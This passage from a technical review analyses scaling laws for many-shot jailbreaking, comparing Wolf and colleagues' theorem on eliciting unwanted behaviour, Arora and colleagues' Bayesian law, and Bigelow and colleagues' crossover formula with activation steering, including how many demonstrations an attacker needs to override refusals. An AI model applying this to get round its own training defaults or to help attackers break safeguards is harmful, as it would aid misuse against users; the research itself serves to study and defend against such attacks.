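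They also prove that longer examples reduce the error even when the concepts are hard to tell apart, because the inputs, as well as the labels, carry information. This may help explain why random labels lowered performance so little in Min and colleagues' tests, since a series of film reviews suggests a sentiment task whatever labels follow them.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied similar reasoning to unwanted behaviour. They concluded that if post-training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

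```
P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊
```

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. P₋ must behave badly after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. And the two sources must remain distinguishable: however much text from P₋ has already appeared, the next sentence from it must raise the log odds of P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average. Under these conditions, a prompt exists that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is:

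```
(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)
```

The prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad source a million times rarer adds only 13.8/β sentences. For two behaviours in Llama models, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, those ranges give a prompt of about one to seven sentences.

These estimates are rough, because nobody can extract P₋ from a real model. Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned to show the unwanted trait. The behaviours they studied were opinions and traits, which were easier to elicit than harmful help in the many-shot tests. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, and an ordinary series of demonstrations may be much less efficient.

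The theorem depends on assumptions that people sometimes leave out when they summarize it as saying that a long enough prompt can elicit anything a model is capable of. The model must contain a source that goes on behaving badly in every context, and the tiny probability it gives to almost every string isn't enough. It is unclear whether such a source survives in Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model, which seems to have learned to treat a long run of bad examples as a cue to refuse. The prompt must also fit in the context window, and Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on length could in theory protect a well-trained model.

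The theorem also extends to two common defences. Placing a fixed piece of well-behaved text at the start raises the required length roughly in proportion to the length of that text. Generating N responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds log(N)/β sentences, which is less than one sentence for 100 responses if β is 5.

Wolf and colleagues tentatively estimated that β was about five times larger in the model trained with reinforcement learning than in its pretrained version. They conjecture that post-training may make a behaviour rarer (lower α) but also easier for a prompt to single out (higher β). If β rises fivefold, log(1/α) must also rise about fivefold to keep the required prompt length the same.

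### The law for two tasks

Arora and colleagues turned the Bayesian account into a formula that researchers can fit to measurements. Suppose there are two tasks, the demonstrated one and the default, with prior probabilities ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. A demonstration has probability P⁺ under the first task and P⁻ under the second. A series of n equally informative demonstrations then has probability (P⁺)^n under the first and (P⁻)^n under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two:

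```
posterior odds = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) · (P⁺/P⁻)^n
```

In practice, a demonstration may count for more or less than one full update, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted learning efficiency, K. This K is unrelated to the K in the power law, which is the floor of the curve.

```
posterior odds = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) · (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)
```

At even odds the left side is 1, and taking logarithms gives the number of demonstrations needed:

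```
n = log(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / (K · log(P⁺/P⁻))
```

If the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 against the demonstrated task, each demonstration is twice as probable under that task as under the default, and K is 0.5, then n = 9.21/(0.5 × 0.693), or about 27. If the prior odds are 100,000,000 to 1 against, n is about 53. The table gives the posterior probability of the demonstrated task in both cases.

| Demonstrations | Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 | Prior odds of 1 to 100,000,000 |
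|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| 27 | 0.54 | 0.0001 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 53 | 0.9999 | 0.49 |
| 60 | 0.99999 | 0.91 |

Making the unwanted task 10,000 times less probable shifts the whole curve about 27 demonstrations to the right and changes nothing else. Each further tenfold reduction in the prior adds another 6.6 demonstrations to the number an attacker needs. Strengthening defaults therefore protects less under the Bayesian law than under the power law, where doubling the intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations by 4 or 16 in the earlier illustrations. Halving K doubles the number needed under the Bayesian law. If P⁺ and P⁻ are equal, demonstrations carry no evidence, so no number of them can override the default.

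The posterior is the probability of a task, not of a response. The law predicts the next response by averaging P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two tasks. This average approaches P⁺ as demonstrations accumulate. If P⁺ is 0.4, the model would give the demonstrated response only about 40% of the time, even when the posterior probability of the demonstrated task is close to 1.

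The law also gives the hundredth demonstration as much weight as the first, an assumption that a later formula drops.

### Tests on small models trained from scratch

Arora and colleagues first tested the law where they knew the true prior. They trained small models with GPT-2's architecture on GINC, a synthetic dataset that Xie and colleagues had designed. The text came in equal amounts from five hidden Markov models, each of which served as a task. Models with one or two layers did not learn from examples, so the averages cover five models with 3 to 16 layers. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as the true priors were.

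The researchers compared their law with the power law, its bounded version, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in log n. The table shows each law's average error, measured on probabilities and divided by the average true probability. For every row but the last, they fitted the laws to the beginning of each curve and scored them on the rest.

| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
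|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| All | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The Bayesian law forecasts best from the first 5% of the points, the case that matters most for predicting a model's behavior on a long prompt from its behavior on a short one. From the first 10%, the power law does slightly better on average, though the Bayesian law still does better for the two smallest models.

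The forecasting advantage also depends on simplifying the Bayesian law. With five tasks, the full law has 31 parameters, and the data do not determine many of them. Arora and colleagues reduced these to 16, about as many as the power law's 15, by setting some of them equal. The full version fits complete curves as well as any of the others, but its forecasting error from the first 5% is 0.182, the worst of all.

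They then tried to suppress four of the five tasks. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on text from the fifth task alone. Small amounts of this training changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other tasks largely intact, as the Bayesian account predicts. With more training, the prior shifted abruptly to the fifth task, and the models became worse at predicting text from the other four. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted.

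The other experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. DPO changed the models' knowledge of every task and even lowered the probabilities they gave to text from the favoured task. This is a problem for the claim that post-training changes only the prior, since developers commonly train assistants on preferences.

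All four laws also fit much worse after post-training. Their average errors were about 0.03 before post-training, about 0.07 after fine-tuning, and between 0.08 and 0.09 after DPO. The Bayesian law did slightly worse than the others after both fine-tuning and DPO.

### Tests on real models

Arora and colleagues then fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They used two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of personality questions, and harmful requests from HarmBench. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled a context window of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens.

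The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the difference between the logistic curve and the Bayesian law was, even though the logistic curve is not based on a theory of learning.

The Bayesian law works well for personas but poorly for refusals, which are the defaults developers care about most. The averages don't show this difference. The law's error ranged from 0.008 to 0.109 on the personality questions and from 0.19 to 1.21 on the harmful requests. An error above 1 means that the typical miss was larger than the average probability being predicted. The harmful-request test is narrow, because it measures the probability of a fixed opening phrase rather than whether the model goes on to help.

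The most direct test of the change-of-prior account compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior on the harmful requests and on all three personality traits, but with enough demonstrations the posterior approached 1 in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of them.

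The fitted values in the paper's own appendix don't quite support this. The table lists the learning efficiency K and the probability P⁺ that the model gives to a correct example once it has identified the task. For the personality questions, the fits cover both the presence and the absence of the trait, so P⁺ has two values.

| Test set | K, base | K, tuned | P⁺, base | P⁺, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
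| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

If tuning had changed only the prior, K and P⁺ would be about the same in both versions. But P⁺ on the harmful requests fell by more than half, to 0.39. With that value, the law predicts that the tuned model would never reach a 50% chance of producing the measured phrase, however many demonstrations it saw. On the personality questions, K fell to between a quarter and just under half of its earlier value, which by itself would make the tuned model need two to four times as many demonstrations.

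These numbers are also uncertain because the speed of learning depends on K and the ratio P⁺/P⁻ together, so a fit can raise one and lower the other and still match the data about as well. The base model also got worse in long prompts, which may explain why its P⁺ on Yes-or-No questions is so close to chance. The comparison is good evidence that instruction tuning lowered the prior and that demonstrations could overcome this in the persona tests, but weak evidence that tuning did nothing else.

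Ackerman and Panickssery's results with the same tuned model make the stronger claim even harder to defend. Their extra fine-tuning flattened the curve, at least up to 48 demonstrations. In the Bayesian law, a lower prior delays the rise but doesn't change how much each demonstration shifts the odds. A very low prior could make the curve look flat over a short range, but a lasting change of slope would need a smaller K or a ratio closer to 1.

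### Whether language models are Bayesian

Other laws fit equally well, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. Shortly before, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) had argued that language models are not Bayesian learners.

Their argument concerns data whose order doesn't matter, such as the outcomes of patients in a clinical trial. Suppose that a model has seen 50 of 100 patients and predicts the outcome of a new one. Now suppose that it first invents outcomes for some of the missing patients, adds them to its prompt, and then predicts. Any single set of invented patients may shift the prediction, but averaged over many sets it should stay the same, because the model has received no new information. This is the martingale property:

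```
p(next observation | data) = p(any later observation | data)
```

Every Bayesian learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant has this property, so a model that lacks it can't be one.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models on simulated data. With 50 coin flips in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a natural-language version about symptoms and disease.

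This rules out exact Bayesian inference in these models, but it is weaker evidence against the law for overrides, because the test lets a model build on its own output, where small errors compound. If the model goes wrong on 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. In a many-shot prompt, someone else supplies the demonstrations and the model only has to predict the next response.

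Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the negative result but argue that the useful question is how much worse a model predicts than a Bayesian learner would. They measure this gap in bits (NLL with base-2 logarithms). After 256 random symbols, Qwen2.5 7B was only 0.020 bits per symbol worse than the Bayesian learner when there were two possible symbols, and 0.039 worse when there were four. The gap was smaller for the 14-billion-parameter version.

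Those figures are weak evidence on their own, because after 256 symbols simply counting frequencies gives nearly the same predictions as Bayesian inference. Short sequences provide better evidence, as Chlon and colleagues recognize. After four symbols drawn from a set of four, counting gives no probability to symbols that haven't appeared, whereas a Bayesian learner gives them some. The Qwen models also gave them some, and their predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to those from counting.

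Random symbols involve little trained default. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) is somewhat more relevant to overrides, because the models tested often assigned unequal probabilities to heads and tails before seeing any flips. Given enough flips, the models updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the remaining error came from the poor starting probabilities rather than from faulty updating.

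The violations may also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

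The order of the demonstrations is the most serious difficulty for the Bayesian account of overrides. Under the two-task law, a single refusal among many harmful examples should have the same effect wherever it appears, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it had a far larger effect at the end of the prompt than at the start. Chlon and colleagues trace much of the order effect in their own tests to the way models encode each token's position. They also prove that a model with large order effects can't be close to Bayesian on data whose order is irrelevant.

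However, a conversation may not be data of that kind. The latest exchange is usually a better guide to the next response than one from 60 exchanges earlier, so a Bayesian learner that expected the task to change over time would also give the latest exchange more weight. Arora and colleagues' law has no term for this, and the number of demonstrations it predicts applies only to prompts whose examples all demonstrate the same behavior.

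## A formula for the number of examples at which behaviour switches, 2025 to 2026

The Bayesian law weights all demonstrations equally, whereas the formula from Bigelow and colleagues gives each further demonstration less weight. They released their paper in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The formula predicts the crossover point N*, the number of demonstrations at which behaviour switches. It also covers activation steering, which changes behaviour by altering a model's internal state instead of its prompt.

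### Why the change looks sudden

The formula works with log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the demonstrated behaviour divided by the probability of everything else. Log odds of 0 mean even odds, and a negative value means that the default is ahead. To turn log odds back into a probability p:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))
```

One intermediate equation in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would make the behaviour less likely as demonstrations accumulate. The final formula has the right sign.

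Converting log odds to probability produces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Raising the log odds from −6 to −5 raises the probability from 0.0025 to 0.0067, which few people would notice in 100 sampled responses. The same step from −1 to 0 raises it from 0.27 to 0.50, and from 5 to 6 raises it from 0.993 to 0.998. As evidence builds up steadily, the behaviour can therefore barely change at first, then change quickly, then level off.

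### How evidence accumulates

By Bayes' rule, the log odds after a prompt are the log prior odds plus the evidence from the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues write b for the log prior odds, which are negative when the model favours its default.

They first assume that each demonstration that contradicts the default provides the same amount of evidence against it. The demonstrated behaviour fits every demonstration, so there is no evidence against it. On this assumption alone, the evidence against the default grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, N, as in the Bayesian law.

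They then add a discount, because earlier studies had found that the NLL of each successive demonstration falls as a power law. If the nth demonstration contributes A·n^(−δ), adding up the contributions gives approximately:

```
total evidence ≈ A·N^(1−δ)/(1 − δ) = γ·N^(1−δ)
```

A and γ are constants, and δ is the discount exponent, between 0 and 1. The paper calls this exponent α, but α is already used here for the exponent of the power law. Every demonstration counts equally when δ is 0. If δ is 0.5, the fourth demonstration adds half as much evidence as the first, and the hundredth adds a tenth as much.

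The finished formula doesn't reproduce the power law that inspired the discount. Well past the crossover point, the NLL of a one-word answer is roughly e^(−log odds), which shrinks much faster than a power law. The discount is therefore best understood as a correction that improves the formula's fit, and power laws elsewhere support it only indirectly.

### Steering as a shift of prior odds

As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network updates a long list of numbers for every token, called the model's internal state at that token. To find a steering direction, Bigelow and colleagues gave the model questions paired with the persona's answer and questions paired with the opposite answer. They averaged the internal states at the end of the prompts in each group and subtracted one average from the other.

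They then added m times this direction to the internal state at one layer. This pushes the model towards the persona when m is positive and away from it when m is negative. The effect was strongest at one layer in each model, such as layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The formula assumes that a model represents a concept such as a persona as a direction in its internal state, nearly at right angles to the directions for other concepts. If so, a weighted sum of the numbers in the state gives the persona's log odds, and adding m times the direction to the state changes those log odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The constant a measures how strongly the model responds, and the researchers estimate it from the data. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, where steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential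 factor, so the log odds of Yes against No change in proportion to m.

Putting the three terms together gives:

```
log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−δ)
```

Steering and the prior odds enter the formula in the same way, so steering shifts the starting point and leaves the value of each demonstration unchanged. Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

```
N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−δ))
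```

This applies when a·m + b is negative. If it is zero or above, the behaviour has reached even odds before the first demonstration.

For example, in a model without steering (m = 0), with γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, N* is 6² = 36 when b is −6 and 12² = 144 when b is −12. The table gives the probability of the demonstrated behaviour in each case.

| Demonstrations | b = −6 | b = −12 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |
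| 16 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 144 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 196 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |

Steering that adds 6 to the log odds would lower the second model's crossover point from 144 examples to 36, and steering that subtracts 6 would raise the first model's from 36 to 144.

With the weaker default, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as the number of demonstrations quadruples from 16 to 64. With the stronger default, the same rise takes slightly less than a doubling, from 100 to 196. Researchers often plot these curves with the number of demonstrations on a logarithmic scale, where the curve for a stronger default rises later but more steeply.

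Whether steering behaves like a change of prior depends on how the experimenter applies it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict coin flips from a record of earlier flips, and steered them with a direction taken from records with 75% and 25% heads. When they altered the internal state only at the last few positions of the record, 16 new flips removed most of the effect, leaving at most 12% in Llama 3.1 8B and 24% in Qwen3 8B. A difference between real records kept 42 to 43% of its effect. A neutral passage of the same length left the steering effect in place, so the new flips must have removed it.

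In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the altered state lasted about as well as a real record. Bigelow and colleagues applied their steering throughout the prompt, and Li and colleagues agree that this kind of steering acts as a constant offset that evidence does not remove. The a·m term therefore describes sustained steering, but it may fail for a single change made partway through a prompt.

### Tests on personas and flipped labels

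Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of Yes-or-No persona questions, which cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used 25 numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, and fitted the formula to results from 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of demonstrations.

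That gave 725 averages for each model and dataset, from which they estimated only four numbers: a, b, γ and δ. The table shows how closely the formula's predictions correlated with measurements that weren't used to fit it, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Test | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for N* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personas, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Personas, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
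| Personas, Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Personas, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |
| Flipped financial labels | 0.96 | – |
| Traits the model already favours | 0.87 | – |

The flipped-label result shows that the formula can also describe a default from pretraining. The weaker result in the last row is for traits such as an interest in science, where b is higher.

These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but they don't show that it can predict behaviour on long prompts from results on short ones. The researchers held out steering strengths, usually three neighbouring ones at a time, and fitted the formula to the results for every number of demonstrations at the other strengths. The formula therefore interpolated between curves that already ran to 128 demonstrations. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate counts, since predictions of N* that were all double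 the true values would correlate perfectly with them.

A more demanding test would fit the formula to short prompts alone. In the example with b = −6, the log odds are −6 with no demonstrations, −4 with 4 and −2 with 16. The gain doubles from 2 to 4 when the number of demonstrations quadruples, so δ is 0.5 and γ is 1. An experimenter could then predict the crossover at 36 demonstrations from prompts with no more than 16.

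With real measurements, such a forecast would be very sensitive to errors in δ. If b is −12 and γ is 1, N* is about 63 when δ is 0.4, 144 when it is 0.5 and about 500 when it is 0.6. A fit that overestimates δ may also overestimate γ, which would partly offset the error, but this offset is less likely to help far beyond the range of the data.

The formula also fails when steering is too strong. On Llama 3.1 8B, it held for values of m between −3 and 3 on the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 0.5, even with many demonstrations. Random answers would also average 0.5, so a reading of 0.5 under very strong steering doesn't indicate a crossover.

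### What a stronger default costs under each law

If training doubles the log odds against a behaviour, an override takes 2^(1/(1−δ)) times as many demonstrations under Bigelow and colleagues' formula. The factor is 2 under the earlier Bayesian law and 2^(1/α) under the earlier power law with no floor.

The power law uses NLL instead of log odds, but the two are almost equal in size for a very unlikely one-word answer. Log odds of −6, for example, correspond to an NLL of 6.002. Doubling the log odds against such an answer therefore roughly doubles the power law's C.

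| Value of δ or α | Bayesian law | Discounted formula | Power law |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 2 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 2 times | 16 times | 2.5 times |

A larger α in the power law means that the model learns faster from demonstrations, while a larger δ in the discounted formula means that later demonstrations count for less. The two formulas agree when the exponent is 0.5, but at other values the same exponent can imply a strong defence under one and a weak defence under the other. A developer therefore can't use an exponent fitted with the power law as δ.

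The comparison also assumes that training changes only the starting odds. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, fine-tuning flattened the curve as well, which in this formula would mean a smaller γ or a larger δ. Learning efficiency, which plays a similar role to γ, can also depend on the examples. In Arora and colleagues' synthetic tests, its fitted value generally rose with the length of each example.

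### How to tell the laws apart

Existing curves don't show which formula is right. Arora and colleagues' comparison on real models was largely inconclusive and predated the discounted formula. Bigelow and colleagues report how well their formula fits, but not how well competing formulas fit the same data.

The steering experiments could provide a direct comparison of the three formulas. Steering changes the starting log odds while the demonstrations stay the same, and an experimenter can measure those odds with no demonstrations in the prompt. N* would then be plotted against the starting log odds in favour of the default, with both on logarithmic scales. The Bayesian law predicts a line with a slope of 1, the discounted formula predicts a slope of 1/(1−δ), and the power law predicts a slope of approximately 1/α.

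Even if the discounted formula and the power law give the same slope, the rest of the curve can still distinguish them. In the next table, all three laws start at log odds of about −6 and reach even odds at 36 demonstrations. The Bayesian column assumes that the model always gives the demonstrated answer once it has identified the task, and the power law has an exponent of 0.60 and no floor.

| Demonstrations | Bayesian law | Discounted formula | Power law |
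|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 100 | Above 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The laws' predictions differ considerably both before and after the crossover. The power law predicts a much more gradual change than the other two, and the Bayesian law predicts the most sudden. Measurements that stop before the crossover miss the differences after it, so testing a single yes-or-no question with anywhere from zero to several times N* demonstrations would be especially useful.

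Averages over many questions are less informative because they can make sudden changes look gradual. If half the questions switched abruptly at 20 demonstrations and the other half at 80, the average would stay near 50% from 20 to 80, even though no individual question would. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages and say that it describes these better than it describes the raw data. Some of the discount they found may therefore come from averaging over questions with different crossover points, rather than from later demonstrations counting less.

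The additive form also needs testing. If prior odds and evidence add, changing the steering strength should shift the log-odds curve by the same amount at every number of demonstrations. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different law, in which evidence supporting a particular answer also multiplies the original log odds by a constant. If demonstrations had this effect too, and it grew with their number, the gap between the curves for different steering strengths would narrow or widen as demonstrations were added.

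### Changing beliefs or copying patterns

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the switch as a change in the model's belief about which persona it should adopt. Copying by induction heads could also produce a sudden switch once the prompt contains enough examples.

In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a version of the crossover formula. They arranged 16 nouns in a grid or a ring and generated text by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours. They then had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continue prompts that mixed stretches of text from the two arrangements.

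As the ring's share of the text increased, the grid's crossover point came later. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying alone can't explain this, because copying circuits would not respond to the competition between the two structures. But a prompt with more ring text also has less grid text at any given length, which could delay the grid's crossover whether the model was inferring a structure or copying.

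Kowalyshyn and colleagues' measurements inside the model are better evidence. When the text was half grid and half ring, the internal states represented both arrangements at once, in separate directions. Replacing the final internal state of a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt shifted the model's predictions towards the grid. In the later layers, the replacement also favoured pairs of words that are neighbours on the grid but had never appeared next to each other in the ring prompt. This effect took more layers to appear than the effect on pairs the model had seen, so they conclude that copying pairs from the prompt and inferring the structure both contribute.

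The formula could describe either process, because it specifies only how the log odds change. But if copying contributes a lot, the crossover point should depend on how closely the demonstrations resemble the final question, and the formula has no term for that.

### Limits of the formula

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, run with compressed weights to save computing power. The formula fitted Llama 3.1 70B equally well, but that model began to match the personas after only a few demonstrations. A crossover point measured on a small model may therefore be much too high for a larger one.

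The formula also reduces every case to two options, the demonstrated behaviour and everything else. That suits Yes-or-No questions, and the flipped-label test suggests it can work with three labels. It works less well when a model abandons its default without adopting the demonstrated behaviour, as Llama 3.1 8B often did with rotated news labels. The predicted probability also always approaches 1, so the formula can't describe a model that levels off at 0.7. Kowalyshyn and colleagues added separate starting and final accuracies to their version to allow for this.

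Bigelow and colleagues present the formula as a way to predict many-shot jailbreaking, but none of their tests measured whether a model would comply with a harmful request. The persona questions need only a one-word answer, and the Bayesian law, which has a similar structure, fitted personas far better than refusals. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on harmful requests. A sigmoid fitted to part of its data predicted success rates in held-out cases with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points.

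## Written instructions against examples, 2025 to 2026

The formulas so far treat a prompt as a series of demonstrations, but most prompts also contain written instructions. One instruction can override a default by itself, and the model can continue to follow it even when examples show the opposite behaviour. The number of demonstrations needed to outweigh an instruction depends on how precise it is, how likely it is to be right, its position in the prompt, and whether the model reasons before answering.

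### Instructions without examples

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested how well an instruction alone overrides a default. They told Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters to pick an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. For questions a model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction, they counted how often it still gave that answer under the altered one.

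The smallest model ignored the instruction on 96% of questions in a reading-comprehension set and on 80% and 71% in two science sets. For the largest model, the figures were about 4%, 0.5% and 1.4%. The rate also fell with model size on the sentiment task. The main exception was MultiArith, an arithmetic set. The largest model solved 97% of its problems but was more likely than the 9-billion-parameter model to ignore the instruction to double the answer.

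An instruction to give the opposite sentiment tests the same reversal as flipped labels, but with one sentence instead of examples. Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations for this reversal in 2023, and there too the larger models were the ones that switched. One sentence may therefore be as effective as dozens of examples for a capable model, though the two studies tested different models. The arithmetic results probably overstate how well the models follow the instruction, since any wrong number counts as success.

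### Counting a description in demonstrations

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure a written description of a task by the number of demonstrations it can replace. They characterize the description by its specificity and reliability. Specificity is how little uncertainty the description leaves about the task, assuming it describes the right one. A step-by-step procedure is more specific than an instruction to write like an accountant, which leaves most of a report open. Reliability is the probability that the description is about the right task. An instruction can be about the wrong task if it is out of date or was meant for something else.

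The effective sample size (ESS) gives the description's value in demonstrations. Suppose that a model sees the description and n demonstrations, and that it would need t demonstrations to reach the same average error without the description. Then:

```
ESS = t − n
```

An ESS of 10 means that the description and 5 demonstrations together are as useful as 15 demonstrations alone.

Their main test of language models is a number-guessing task. Each prompt lists n numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 and asks for the next one. The model has to estimate the curve's mean, which the prompt doesn't give. A description adds a sentence about where that mean came from, such as a second bell curve centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, so this description is as precise as 60²/10² = 36 of the listed numbers.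 Nguyen and colleagues call this ratio c. If m is the mean in the description and ȳ is the average of the listed numbers, the best prediction is:

```
(c·m + n·ȳ)/(c + n)
```

With c = 36, m = 510 and listed numbers that average 600, the best prediction is 512 after one number, 519 after 4 and 555 after 36. The description and the examples have equal weight after 36 numbers, and the examples have more weight after that. The description still has a quarter of the weight after 108 numbers. A standard deviation of 30 in the description would lower c to 4, and the prediction would reach 555 after 4 numbers.

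The formula assumes the description is correct, even when there is good reason to doubt it. After 36 numbers, the average of 600 is accurate to within about 10, and the 510 is supposed to be equally accurate. The gap of 90 between them is more than six times what chance would normally produce. A sensible reader would have concluded that the description was wrong long before the 36th number.

### When the instruction may be wrong

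Nguyen and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt gives the description a 10% chance of being wrong. In that case, the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. A Bayesian predictor then updates π, the probability that the description is right, as the numbers come in:

```
prediction = π·(c·m + n·ȳ)/(c + n) + (1 − π)·ȳ
```

The table applies this rule to the same illustration, with the listed numbers averaging 600 throughout.

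| Numbers listed | Prediction if the description is certain | Probability that it is right, starting from 90% | Prediction with that doubt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 512 | 0.95 | 517 |
| 4 | 519 | 0.64 | 548 |
| 8 | 526 | 0.08 | 594 |
| 16 | 538 | Below 0.001 | 600 |
| 36 | 555 | Below 0.001 | 600 |

A 10% chance that the description is wrong moves the halfway point from 36 numbers to between 4 and 5. The switch from the description to the examples is also much more sudden, because the predictor stops using the description instead of averaging it with the examples. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the same 10% chance lowers the ideal ESS from 34.6 to 5.0 across their 200 test tasks.

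Doubt matters even more before the first example. Nguyen and colleagues show this for tasks with d unknown quantities, where each demonstration gives information about a mixture of them. A fully reliable description leaves an error of d/c. When little else is known about the task, t demonstrations leave an error of d/(t − d − 1), so the two match when:

```
t = c + d + 1
```

With c = 100 and d = 5, that is 106 demonstrations. If there is a 10% chance that the description is irrelevant, its value before any demonstrations falls to 4.7. Making it more precise hardly helps, because the ceiling is roughly p²·d, where p is the reliability. But after 100 demonstrations, the same description is worth 83.5 more demonstrations, because the examples have usually confirmed it by then. A few examples can therefore make a precise but doubtful instruction much more useful.

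A choice between two behaviours has no midpoint, so the examples have to make the demonstrated behaviour more likely than the instructed one. Suppose a model favours neither behaviour, then reads an instruction to use one of them. If the instruction has a 10% chance of being irrelevant, the odds in favour of that behaviour are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. The next table gives the number of contrary demonstrations that would bring the odds back to even under the two laws from the previous sections. The Bayesian column assumes, as before, that each demonstration is twice as probable under the demonstrated behaviour as under the other, and that the learning efficiency is 0.5. The discounted column uses γ = 1 and δ = 0.5.

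| Chance that the instruction is irrelevant | Odds in its favour | Bayesian law | Discounted formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 19 to 1 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 1% | 199 to 1 | 15 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 to 1 | 22 | 58 |

These values are illustrative, but they show why the number of examples needed to override a given instruction varies between models. A model that assigns a very low probability to instructions being wrong needs far more contrary examples than one that has learned to expect mistakes in them.

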